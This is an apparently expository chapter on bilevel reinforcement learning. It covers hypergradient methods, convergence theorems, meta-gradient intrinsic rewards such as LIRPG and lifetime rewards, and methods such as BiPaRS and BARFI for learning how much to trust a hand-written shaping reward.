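The bracketed term, which Shen and colleagues call the *value penalty*, is the amount by which the policy's return under the learned reward falls short of the best possible return. As the weight λ grows, the policy has to stay closer to the best one for that reward.

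The gradient of the penalty with respect to φ is the difference between two averages of the reward's derivative, ∇_φ r_φ, one along trajectories of the best policy and the other along trajectories of the policy θ. Neither average requires a second derivative.

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a procedure with two policies. For each setting of the reward, they train one policy on J and another on J + δF, where δ = 1/λ is small. The second policy leans slightly towards what the outer signal favours. When F depends on the reward only through the policy, the estimated hypergradient is

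[ ∇_φ J(θ_δ, φ) − ∇_φ J(θ*, φ) ] / δ

where θ_δ is the second policy and θ* the first. A reward parameter goes up if the second policy collects more of what that parameter pays for.

In the example, adding δF to the objective is the same as adding δ to η. At η = 0 and τ = 1, the policies trained with and without δF pick A with probabilities sigmoid(δ) and 0.5. The estimate is 0.231 with δ = 1 and 0.2498 with δ = 0.1, while the exact value is 0.25.

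A smaller δ reduces the bias but magnifies noise. Suppose the program estimates each probability from 10,000 sampled actions. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of about 0.007. Dividing by δ = 0.1 raises the error to 0.07, more than a quarter of the true hypergradient. With δ = 0.01, the error is 0.7 and the estimate is useless. Dividing by δ also magnifies any error left by stopping training before the two policies reach their optima.

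Shen and colleagues show that to keep the policy's shortfall below g, the weight λ on the value penalty has to grow in proportion to 1/g. They also propose a *Bellman penalty*, which uses the best policy's Q-values to compare the policy's choices with the best ones in each state. Its weight has to grow only in proportion to 1/√g, but g is then the limit on the shortfall as measured by the Bellman penalty.

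Their algorithm updates the reward and one policy together, but every step also needs a nearly optimal policy for the current reward, which requires an inner training loop. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the inner loop by updating the reward and the policies at the same time, with larger steps for the policies.

### Using the formula for the best policy

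Yang and colleagues found a way to calculate the hypergradient without second derivatives or a penalty. Their method, SoBiRL, uses the fact that the entropy bonus gives the best policy a known form. If Q* and V* are the best achievable values of an action and of a state, with the bonus included, then

log π*(a | s) = ( Q*(s, a) − V*(s) ) / τ

Differentiating both sides shows how each action's probability changes with the reward. The derivative of Q*(s, a) is the discounted sum of ∇_φ r_φ that the best policy collects after taking action a in state s. This is a Q-function with ∇_φ r_φ in place of the reward, so a program can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the discounted derivatives.

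The hypergradient is the average over trajectories of the outer score times the sum of (∇Q* − ∇V*)/τ along the trajectory, plus the direct term from the chain rule. In the example, A has an outer score of 1, ∇Q* is 1 for A, and ∇V* is p. The policy picks A with probability p, so the average is p(1 − p)/τ, the same as before.

This works without strong convexity because Yang and colleagues apply implicit differentiation to the values of the states rather than to the policy's parameters. V* solves an equation that computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow. Applying this equation once multiplies the largest error in the values by at most the discount factor γ, which is less than 1. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and the matrix that must be inverted to compute the derivative always has an inverse. The proof covers MDPs with finitely many states and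 actions.

They tested SoBiRL with neural networks on three Atari games and three simulated robots, giving each method preference labels on 3,000 pairs of trajectories. In the game BeamRider, SoBiRL scored 8,460 on average over five runs, against 6,125 for a standard method that alternates between refitting the reward and training the policy. The standard method's reward predicted about 85% of preferences correctly, and SoBiRL's only about 54%. This looks like a real example of the pattern in the four-outcome table, where the reward that misorders more pairs trains the better policy.

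These results call for caution because the scores varied widely between runs, with a spread of about 2,000 points for SoBiRL. SoBiRL's outer objective was to predict preferences, but its learned reward did little better than chance, so it did not clearly succeed at that. Yang and colleagues attribute SoBiRL's performance to the part of the hypergradient that passes through the policy, which they think encourages the search for more useful rewards, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. A learner trained on the true reward also beat SoBiRL on five of the six tasks.

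The estimate is also hard to obtain in large environments. ∇V*(s) is an average over all the actions available in s, so estimating it takes several trajectories that start from s. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state. They report that SoBiRL's experiments avoided this problem by keeping only the first step of the sum, which gives a cruder hypergradient than the one in the theory.

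The hypergradient contains the covariance between an action's outer score and its ∇Q*. Subtracting the average from either quantity gives the same covariance, so Kudo and colleagues rearrange the formula to subtract it from the outer score instead of from ∇Q*. The outer score is a single number, and ordinary reinforcement learning already has good ways to estimate its average in a state. In the example, A's outer score is 1 − p above average and its ∇Q* is 1, which again leads to p(1 − p)/τ. They report that their version works better with a weak entropy bonus than an earlier method, HPGD, which often got stuck. Both methods still divide by τ, so a weak bonus magnifies any remaining error.

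### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Theorists measure progress by the squared length of the hypergradient, averaged over the outer updates, and ask how much work it takes to bring this average below a small number ε. *Iteration complexity* is the number of outer updates needed, and *sample complexity* is the number of interactions with the environment. The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

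| | States and actions | Outer updates | Samples | Main condition on the inner problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Finite | λ/ε | No bound | A solver returns nearly optimal policies |
| Yang and colleagues, version for sampled data | Finite | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^3.5 | Entropy bonus |
| Gaur and colleagues | Continuous | 1/ε | 1/ε³ | J + δF has no misleading flat regions |
| Saxena and colleagues | Continuous | 1/ε | 1/ε² | J has no misleading flat regions, and its Hessian has an inverse at the chosen optimum |

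The last row comes from *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, July 2026), which improved on the 2025 bound. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of samples by 1,000 under the 2025 bound and by 100 under the new one.

The improvement comes from removing δ. In the penalty method, the squared bias is about δ² and the squared noise is about 1/(δ²B), where B is the batch size. Bringing both down to ε requires δ² = ε and B = 1/ε². With 1/ε outer updates, the total number of samples is 1/ε³. Saxena and colleagues start from the same formula for the best policy as SoBiRL, and that formula doesn't contain δ. Their squared noise is about 1/B, so a batch of 1/ε is enough and the total is 1/ε².

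The formula also extends to policies that can't represent the exact optimum, as is usual with neural networks, but this adds error terms that more data won't remove. One measures how closely the policy network can represent that optimum, and another how closely a second network can approximate the Q-function. If either network is too small, the hypergradient stays inaccurate however long the outer loop runs.

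The "no misleading flat regions" condition is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition. For a function f that the learner wants to minimize, with lowest value f*, it requires

½ ‖∇f‖² ≥ μ ( f − f* )

for some fixed μ above zero. A policy that is far from optimal must therefore have a large gradient, so gradient steps improve it quickly. There may be several optima, but no poor policy at which learning stalls.

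The two-action example fails this condition if θ can take any value. With η = 1, no entropy bonus and θ = −10, the policy almost never picks A and gives up nearly all of the available reward, yet its gradient is only 0.000045. A bonus with τ = 1 raises the gradient only to 0.0005. The condition can hold if every action keeps some minimum probability, as Gaur and colleagues assume. With many possible actions, however, that minimum may be very small, which worsens the constants in the bound. Yang and colleagues prove a slower rate without the PL condition, but their theorem requires a finite list of states. Because the two results rest on different assumptions, the slower rate doesn't make theirs the weaker one.

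All of these theorems guarantee an approximate *stationary point*, where small changes to the reward make almost no difference to F. This point could be the best reward, a local peak or a plateau. In the example with τ = 0.1 and η = −1, the policy picks A about once in 22,000 tries, and the squared hypergradient is about 0.0000002, which satisfies a very strict ε.

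## Intrinsic rewards learned by meta-gradient

An *intrinsic reward* is a learned reward that a policy receives in addition to the evaluation reward or in place of it. Sorg and colleagues introduced the first gradient method for tuning one in 2010, as part of the work on optimal rewards, because they wanted something faster than testing thousands of candidates. Their method, PGRD (policy gradient for reward design), differentiates through a planner, while later methods differentiate through the policy's learning.

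### Differentiating through a planner

A PGRD agent doesn't train a policy. At every step it uses a model of the world to look d steps ahead and score each action:

Q_d(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b)

T(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability of reaching s′, and Q₀ is r_φ(s, a). The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ_d), where κ sets how strongly it favours the action with the highest Q_d. Since a fixed calculation turns φ into action probabilities, Sorg and colleagues treat φ as the policy's parameters and improve φ by an ordinary policy gradient on the evaluation reward.

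This requires the derivative of each score with respect to φ, which has almost the same form as the planning formula:

∇Q_d(s, a) = ∇r_φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) ∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*)

Here b* is the best-scoring action in s′. The agent can compute this while it plans. It also keeps a decaying record of how φ influenced its recent choices. When evaluation reward arrives, it adjusts φ to make those choices more likely.

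PGRD needs a model to plan with, a reward that is differentiable in φ, and some randomness in the choice of action. The model doesn't have to be correct. If the scores C(s, a) would produce the best possible behaviour, then setting the reward to C(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max_b C(s′, b) makes unlimited planning return exactly C, whatever errors the model T contains. Sorg and colleagues tested this in their world of three corridors with a model that left out the walls. Agents at every planning depth eventually ate worms at the best possible rate, but they took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. The agent that didn't plan learned fastest.

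At planning depth 0, the score is the reward itself, so PGRD becomes an ordinary policy gradient method and the reward is a table of the agent's preferences among actions. An outer loop with one reward parameter for every state and action can encode an entire policy in the reward. Sorg and colleagues also tested a reward with fewer parameters, which can't encode as much. It depended mainly on how recently the agent had visited a place or taken an action there. With this smaller reward and a correct model, agents that planned three to five steps ahead reached the optimum faster than with the full table, but agents that planned fewer steps never reached it.

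### LIRPG: differentiating through one policy update

Most reinforcement learners have no model to plan with, and they store what they have learned in the weights of a policy. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to them. Their method, LIRPG, repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy π_θ and record an episode.
2. Update the policy on both rewards. If r^E is the evaluation reward, λ the weight of the intrinsic reward and G_t the discounted sum of r^E + λr_φ from step t onwards, then θ′ = θ + α Σ_t G_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).
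3. Calculate how θ′ would have changed with φ: dθ′/dφ = αλ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) [ Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_φ r_φ(s_i, a_i) ]ᵀ.
4. Estimate how the evaluation return changes with θ′. If G^E_t is the discounted sum of r^E alone, the estimate is g = Σ_t G^E_t ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t).
5. Update the intrinsic reward: φ ← φ + β (dθ′/dφ)ᵀ g.

Gradient ascent therefore trains the policy on the sum of the two rewards, and the intrinsic reward's parameters on the evaluation reward alone. Step 3 has no evaluation-reward term because that reward doesn't depend on φ.

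Step 4 should ideally use a fresh episode from the updated policy, but that would double the data needed, so LIRPG reuses the old episode and corrects for the mismatch with an *importance ratio*. If the updated policy takes an action with probability 0.3 and the old one took it with probability 0.2, that action is weighted by 1.5. The ratio corrects only the choice at time step t. The rest of the episode still reflects the old policy, although one small update shouldn't make much difference.

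Reusing the episode also introduces a bias, as the two-action example shows. At η = 0 the hypergradient through one update is 0.0625. If a single sampled action supplies both factors of the product, the estimate is 0.25 for action A and zero for action B, which averages to 0.125, twice the correct value. The error is inversely proportional to the number of sampled actions, so with the 80 actions per update of the Atari experiments it would be about 1% in this example. It may shrink more slowly in a game where the agent rarely sees the same situation twice. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one-update derivative to tune a coefficient of the policy update instead of a reward, and it takes the two factors from separate batches of data.

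### Results on games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh first tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games by adding it to A2C, a policy gradient method that was a reasonably strong baseline at the time. They chose games on which A2C did well but still had room to improve, and ran each agent five times for 50 million steps. LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, on a scale normalized by human scores. On every game except SpaceInvaders and Asterix, LIRPG also beat an agent that received a small constant bonus for every step it stayed alive.

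The comparison with plain A2C favours LIRPG because A2C kept its default settings, while the plotted LIRPG results use the best settings from a search over six values of λ and four values of a second weight. If the intrinsic reward made no difference and the search covered all 24 combinations, the best setting would still beat the baseline on any given game 24 times out of 25, and LIRPG would win on all 15 games more than half the time. The size of the gains is therefore better evidence than the number of wins, though the search inflates the gains too.

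The second experiment is cleaner because LIRPG used the same settings on every task. The learner was PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and it controlled five simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. To make the tasks harder, Zheng, Oh and Singh gave the accumulated evaluation reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, LIRPG clearly improved on PPO for four of the bodies and did worse on the fifth, the four-legged Ant.

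They then trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, so that the evaluation reward affected the policy only through the reward network. Performance was about the same as with both rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The network must have learned a good deal about the task, since a robot would never learn to run forwards from a bonus for staying alive. One plausible explanation is that the network learned which actions lead to later reward and rewarded them immediately, which would be especially useful when the evaluation reward is delayed.

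These experiments train the reward and the policy together on a single task, so they don't show whether the finished reward would help a new learner. LIRPG also works only with policy gradient learners, because step 3 uses ∇_θ log π_θ. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) extends the update to any reinforcement learner with a method called EXPLORS, which calculates the derivative using a simplified learner that plans a few steps ahead, much as PGRD does. But the derivative then describes the simplified learner, not the one that trains on the reward.

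### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the lifetime setting of the optimal reward framework in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* Each lifetime starts with a randomly initialized policy and a task drawn from a distribution, and lasts for many episodes. Only the reward function carries over to the next lifetime. The policy is trained only on the intrinsic reward, while the reward function is trained on the total evaluation reward that the agent collects over the lifetime.

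A recurrent neural network, which has memory, computes the intrinsic reward from the whole history of the lifetime so far. It can therefore reward the agent for visiting a place in episode 3 because the agent didn't go there in episodes 1 or 2, even though the policy carries information between episodes only through its weights.

Because a lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, the method truncates the derivative after five and trains a second recurrent network, the *lifetime value function* V, to estimate the evaluation reward still to come in the agent's life. The outer loop scores an action by

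r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n} + γ^n V(h_{t+n})

where h_{t+n} is the history up to n steps later. If an episode earns little but reveals something useful, V rises and the outer loop can reward the exploration. The truncation still biases the derivative, however.

Zheng and colleagues designed four sets of grid-world tasks to find out what such a reward could learn:

| Tasks | What varies | What the learned reward encouraged |
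|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms, 200 episodes per lifetime | The location of an invisible goal | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC, 50 episodes | The values of three objects | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then keeping to the better of A and C |
| Key-Box, 5,000 episodes | The values of three boxes, and all positions in each episode | Fetching a key first, then exploring the boxes |
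| Non-stationary ABC, 1,000 episodes | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Choosing the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the outer signal has to cover the whole lifetime. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with every value in each range equally likely. An agent that always picks C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A once earns 0.25 less than that on average, but an agent that has tried both A and C and keeps the better one earns about 0.40 in every later episode. An outer signal that counts only the current episode would penalize trying A. When Zheng and colleagues used such a signal, the learned reward did worse on Random ABC, Key-Box and Non-stationary ABC. Removing the history also made performance much worse.

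With the full method, new agents on Random ABC performed nearly as well as a hand-designed strategy that tries A, then C, then keeps the better one. In Key-Box, where the objects can be arranged in more than three billion ways, agents trained on the evaluation reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the learned reward explored nearly optimally. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before each swap, although the agent was still choosing the best object. This made the policy more random and helped it recover quickly after the swap. Like the winning reward in Hungry-Thirsty, this one would be a misleading description of the goal.

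Other agents in these tests received hand-designed exploration bonuses, such as extra reward for rarely visited states. They generally did worse than agents trained with the learned reward, but they started each lifetime with no knowledge of the task family, whereas the learned reward had been trained for 200,000 outer updates. A fairer comparison is with methods that also learn across lifetimes. RL² trains a recurrent network to choose actions directly, with a memory that spans episodes. MAML trains starting weights from which a policy can adapt quickly. RL² performed better than the learned reward because its agents could already move around the grid, while agents with the learned reward started from a random policy. By the end of a lifetime, the learned reward had overtaken MAML and nearly caught up with RL².

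### Transfer to other learners and other actions

A policy can become useless if the same actions start to have different effects, because it stores how to act, while a reward for reaching certain states doesn't depend on which action leads there. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC by swapping left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the old reward, while RL² and MAML did poorly. The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, which the policies from RL² and MAML couldn't use.

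Q-learning agents also learned usefully from the reward, although the outer loop had trained it with policy gradient learners. This is consistent with the finding that the best reward depends on the learner. Zheng and colleagues compared the transferred reward with the evaluation reward, and a reward trained specifically for Q-learning might have done better than either. The transfer tests used the same small room and the same kinds of object, so they provide little evidence about whether the reward would transfer to a different task.

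### Training the reward without meta-gradients

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, avoid differentiating through the learner by treating the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent whose actions are the policy's rewards. A recurrent network reads the history and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the program samples a reward. PPO trains this network to increase the evaluation reward over the policy's lifetime. If the policy does well after receiving certain rewards, similar rewards become more likely.

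The outer loop doesn't use any information about how the policy learns, so the policy can use PPO or any other method, and no second derivatives are needed. The drawback is that this approach gives a noisier estimate of which rewards helped, because it relies on the results of many lifetimes, whereas a meta-gradient uses the known form of the policy update.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested intrinsic rewards learned by meta-gradient on a simulated robot arm that had only 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn each task. The arm had to reach a position, close a door or press a button. For each task, the outer loop trained the reward on 50 variations with different goals or object positions, and the researchers then evaluated it on 50 new ones. Policies trained on the learned reward succeeded much more often than policies trained on a hand-written dense reward, and those rewarded only for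 success made little or no progress. Performance was as good on the new variations as on the old ones.

In a harder test, the outer loop trained on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window, and the evaluation used five new kinds, such as pulling a lever. The learned reward still improved the policies on the new kinds, but they succeeded far less often than on the training tasks.

During evaluation, the reward network received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded. But its training used a hand-written dense reward as the outer signal, so somebody still had to write one for every training task. Pappalardo and colleagues also don't count the computation used for that training, and they used only three runs for the learned reward. They didn't compare their method directly with meta-gradients, so it isn't clear how much the extra noise matters in practice.

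### From learned rewards to learned update rules

Pappalardo and colleagues also used their method to learn an *advantage function*, which scores each action directly instead of assigning rewards that the learner then adds up. It did slightly better than the learned reward, although the difference was statistically significant only for pressing the button and for the ten kinds of training task. A reward is practical because any reinforcement learner can use one, but the outer loop can also adjust other parts of a learner to make it improve faster.

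*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had already gone further in 2020 by learning the whole update rule, meaning both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this approach. Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh worked on both DiscoRL and LIRPG. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input and produces the loss function that the agent minimizes. Some of the predictions have no predefined meaning. The outer loop trains a large population of agents in different environments, measures how well they perform, and uses the meta-gradient to adjust the meta-network, which all the agents share.

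Oh and colleagues first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those families to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that training on more varied environments improved them. Some of the predictions that had no assigned meaning came to anticipate large rewards. These results are much stronger evidence than the 2018 Atari results that meta-gradients can work at scale, though the heavy computation required several engineering techniques. They aren't evidence about learned rewards, because DiscoRL uses the reward each environment provides and changes only how the agent learns from it.

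Other recent work also keeps the reward fixed. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains an exploratory policy on each of several intrinsic rewards chosen in advance. It then uses the evaluation reward that those policies find to improve a separate base policy. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches for whole update rules written as programs and doesn't use meta-gradients.

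Researchers have only begun to study how far learned rules transfer to new settings. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines how Disco103, a rule learned from agents training alone, works alongside a teammate that is also learning. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced the human-designed games with 16 randomly generated environments and found it unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. It is also not settled which way of learning an algorithm works best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of "a severe lack of comparison" between the approaches.

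## Learning how far to trust a hand-written shaping reward

LIRPG learns an intrinsic reward from scratch, even though the designer of a task usually has some idea of how to do the task. Designers often express such ideas as a *shaping reward*, a hand-written reward that they add to the evaluation reward to speed up learning. For example, if a robot earns a point only when it reaches a door, the designer might also reward it for every step towards the door.

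A shaping reward can also teach the wrong behaviour. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) trained a policy gradient learner in a small grid world. It received 100 points for reaching a corner, which ended the episode, and 50 points each time it entered the central square, which lay on the way. Two visits to the centre earned as many points as reaching the corner, and the learner trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to circle around the centre.

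When the quality of a shaping reward is unknown, a bilevel method can learn how much weight to give it. The outer loop adjusts the weighting based on the evaluation reward that the resulting policy earns.

### Potential-based shaping and its limits

An older safeguard restricts the form of the hint instead of learning its weight. In *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The learner then trains on

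r^E(s, a) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r^E is the evaluation reward. Suppose the central square has a potential of 50, every other square has a potential of zero, and γ is 0.99. Entering the centre earns 49.5 points. Leaving it on the next step costs 50, which discounting reduces to 49.5, so circling earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens along any trajectory. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so if the final state has zero potential, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best even if the hint is poor.

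Gupta and colleagues argue that this form of shaping also limits how much a good hint can help. From any step t onwards, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s_t), whichever action the learner takes at that step. Subtracting the same number from every action's return leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. For Q-learning, they cite Eric Wiewiora's proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with different Q estimates.

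The potential does affect the noise in the gradient estimate. In the two-action example, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, a learner that picks each action half the time gets a sampled gradient of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, which averages to 0.25. A potential of 0.5 makes both samples equal to 0.25 and removes the noise. With a potential of 3, the samples are −1 and 1.5. The average is still 0.25, but the variance is 25 times what it was without shaping. A designer who greatly overestimates the value of a state can therefore slow the learner down.

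These results apply to learners that use the full return. A learner that relies on its own value estimates may still benefit from a good potential, because the potential changes the values it has to estimate.

Another limit is that Φ depends only on the state, while many useful hints are about actions. Gupta and colleagues tested a potential that depends on both state and action in CartPole, where the learner must keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Their hint gave 5 points for the action that a well-tuned hand-written controller would take and −1 for any other. Learners that added this hint directly to the evaluation reward scored 498.9, but those that used it as a potential scored 9.0. When the hint was reversed to favour bad actions, learners that used it as a potential scored 500.

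Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to discounting, since a learner that always follows the hint gets 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 per step. The effect seems larger than that, because the added rewards from step t onwards now cancel to leave minus the hint for the action taken at step t. The learner therefore loses 5 points for following good advice and gains 1 for ignoring it, which also explains why the reversed hint worked so well. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, also look for action-dependent shaping that keeps the guarantee.

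### BiPaRS: a weight for every state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, allow any hint and learn where to use it. Their method, BiPaRS, trains the policy on

r^E(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) r^H(s, a)

where r^H is the hint and z_φ is a small neural network that outputs a weight. Every weight starts near 1, so the policy begins by training on the full hint. A weight of zero removes the hint, and a negative weight reverses it.

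Hu and colleagues tried three ways of approximating the hypergradient:

- *Explicit mapping* gives the weights to the policy as an extra input and differentiates the policy with respect to that input. This is cheap, but it measures how the policy reacts to seeing a weight, which may differ from how training on that weight would change it. The weights are also a function of the state, so they add no information and the policy could learn to ignore them.
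- *Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does.
- *Incremental meta-gradient learning* also carries forward the derivative from earlier updates. It needs second derivatives, which were too expensive for the largest simulated robot, Humanoid. For that task, Hu and colleagues used a smaller policy network and dropped the second-derivative term.

They tested all three with PPO in a version of CartPole that lasts up to 200 steps and gives an evaluation reward of −1 if the pole falls and zero otherwise. A helpful shaping reward added 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. When the learner could only choose between pushing left and right, PPO without the shaping reward kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and every shaping method came close to 200. When it could also choose how hard to push, shaping made little difference to the score.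 The average weight on the shaping reward still rose from 1 to 1.5 with the meta-gradient and to 1.8 with the incremental version.

A harmful hint subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the pole moved closer to upright. Learners that used this hint in full did badly throughout, as did those that used a method for converting arbitrary hints into potentials. When the force was adjustable, BiPaRS reached about 130 steps with explicit mapping and about 180 with the other two approximations, close to what PPO achieved without a hint. The learned weights became negative, so the penalty for straightening the pole became a reward.

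Hu and colleagues then trained new policies on the weights learned in that test. These policies learned faster than the first ones and ended up better than the policies PPO learned without a hint. The LIRPG experiments didn't include this useful check.

A hint that is always wrong contains as much information as one that is always right, and a single negative weight is enough to correct it. Hu and colleagues found that an agent with one adjustable weight for the whole task learned faster than one using BiPaRS, whether the hint was helpful or harmful. BiPaRS, with its more complex network, did best only when they made the hint helpful for poles leaning right and harmful for poles leaning left. Its weights then varied considerably between states.

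With random hints between −1 and 1, BiPaRS did better than the other shaping methods. The outer loop reduced the damage from these useless hints, but in the version with two actions BiPaRS still reached only about 150 steps, compared with 170 for PPO without any hint.

### BARFI: blending the hint with a learned correction

BARFI, the method of Gupta and colleagues, can also change the weight of the evaluation reward and add a reward of its own:

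r_φ(s, a) = f(s, a) + φ₂ r^E(s, a) + φ₃ r^H(s, a)

The learned term f can reward or penalize behaviour that the hint doesn't cover. In the smaller tasks, φ₂ and φ₃ are functions of the state, so the outer loop can use the hint in some states and reject it in others. The program computes the hypergradient by implicit differentiation, approximating the inverse Hessian with a short series.

Many blends lead to equally good policies. One of them ignores the hint completely, which is safe but wastes any help the hint could give. To choose between such blends, Gupta and colleagues let the outer loop adjust the learner's discount factor too, and subtract a penalty that grows with it. The outer objective is

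J(θ(φ, γ_in)) − λ γ_in

where J is the return under the evaluation reward with its original discount factor, γ_in is the discount factor that the inner loop uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

A low discount factor γ_in makes the learner short-sighted. With γ_in = 0.5, a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps later is discounted to about 0.00003, so a reward for reaching a distant goal barely affects what the learner does now. The policy can do well only if r_φ indicates immediately which action is good. Frequent rewards don't guarantee this. For example, a learner that considers only the next reward can't choose a direction if it gets −1 at every step until it reaches the goal. Penalizing γ_in therefore favours rewards that are both immediate and informative.

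The penalty is small compared with the task score. In CartPole, λ was 4, so lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0 gained about four points, while a good policy scored up to 500. Gupta and colleagues report that the learned discount factor fell during training.

A short-sighted learner no longer has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions, but the outer loop has to build those consequences into the reward. When γ_in is zero, the ideal reward for an action is its long-term value, much as in PGRD at planning depth 0.

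Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with learners that used the whole hint and learners that used it as a potential. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it earns 1 point at the top. The good hint rewarded the car for pushing in the direction it was already moving, and a less reliable hint rewarded it for speed.

| | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, reversed hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, speed hint |
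|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Whole hint added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. In CartPole, it scored slightly lower than using the whole hint when the hint was good, but this loss was small compared with the protection it gave when the hint was bad. The speed hint depends only on the state, so potential-based shaping can use it with a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee doesn't make the best policy any easier to find, and the car still failed to reach the top.

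In the grid world, BARFI gave the central square a negative weight, which stopped the circling. Another hint, also tested there, rewarded the learner for staying away from the goal while near the start and for approaching the goal once close to it. BARFI cancelled the first part and kept the second.

The largest test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The evaluation reward was forward movement, and the auxiliary reward was a penalty for the force applied at the joints. The blend had just two adjustable numbers, a constant and the weight of the penalty. All the methods learned to run with the standard penalty. When the penalty was four times larger, only BARFI and a version of it that unrolls the policy updates made progress.

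### Correcting errors in the learning algorithm

Gupta and colleagues also claim that the learned reward can correct errors in the learning algorithm itself. One common error is to leave out the factor γ^t that reduces the influence of later steps in the policy gradient. Most implementations do this because the learner then makes better use of its data, but the resulting update isn't the gradient of any function and can lead to a worse policy.

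They prove that a suitable reward makes the faulty update equal to the correct one. The construction sets γ_in to zero and uses

r_φ(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) · d_γ(s, a) / d(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the expected number of times in an episode that the policy takes action a in state s, and d_γ(s, a) is the same count with each occurrence at step t weighted by γ^t. If γ is 0.99 and the policy takes action a in state s only at step 50, the ratio d_γ(s, a)/d(s, a) is 0.61, which restores the factor γ^50 that the algorithm left out. A similar construction corrects for training on episodes from an older policy.

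The proof shows that such a reward exists, but the outer loop would have trouble finding it. The formula contains Q_π, which reinforcement learning itself has to estimate and which changes whenever the policy does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen family of rewards must include the right one and that the outer loop must be able to identify it. Their experiments vary the hints but don't test this correction separately. BARFI's inner loop reuses old episodes without adjusting for the change in policy, so its good results are indirect evidence that it can cope with some bias of this kind.

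### How much the outer loop has to see

Both BiPaRS and BARFI begin by training on the full hint, so a bad hint does harm until the outer loop has made enough updates to overcome it. Hu and colleagues chose the learning rate for BiPaRS's weights already knowing whether the hint was helpful. They set it to 0.00001 in the CartPole test with the helpful hint and to 0.0005, 50 times higher, in the tests with harmful and random hints, explaining that they wanted the weights to move away from 1 quickly.

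That choice weakens the claim that BiPaRS adapts to hints of unknown quality. At the lower rate, the largest reported change in the average weight was from 1 to 1.8. An equal change in the other direction would have left the weight at 0.2, so the policy would still have been following the harmful hint at the end of training. A designer who knew that a hint was harmful could delete it. A fairer test would use one learning rate for every hint.

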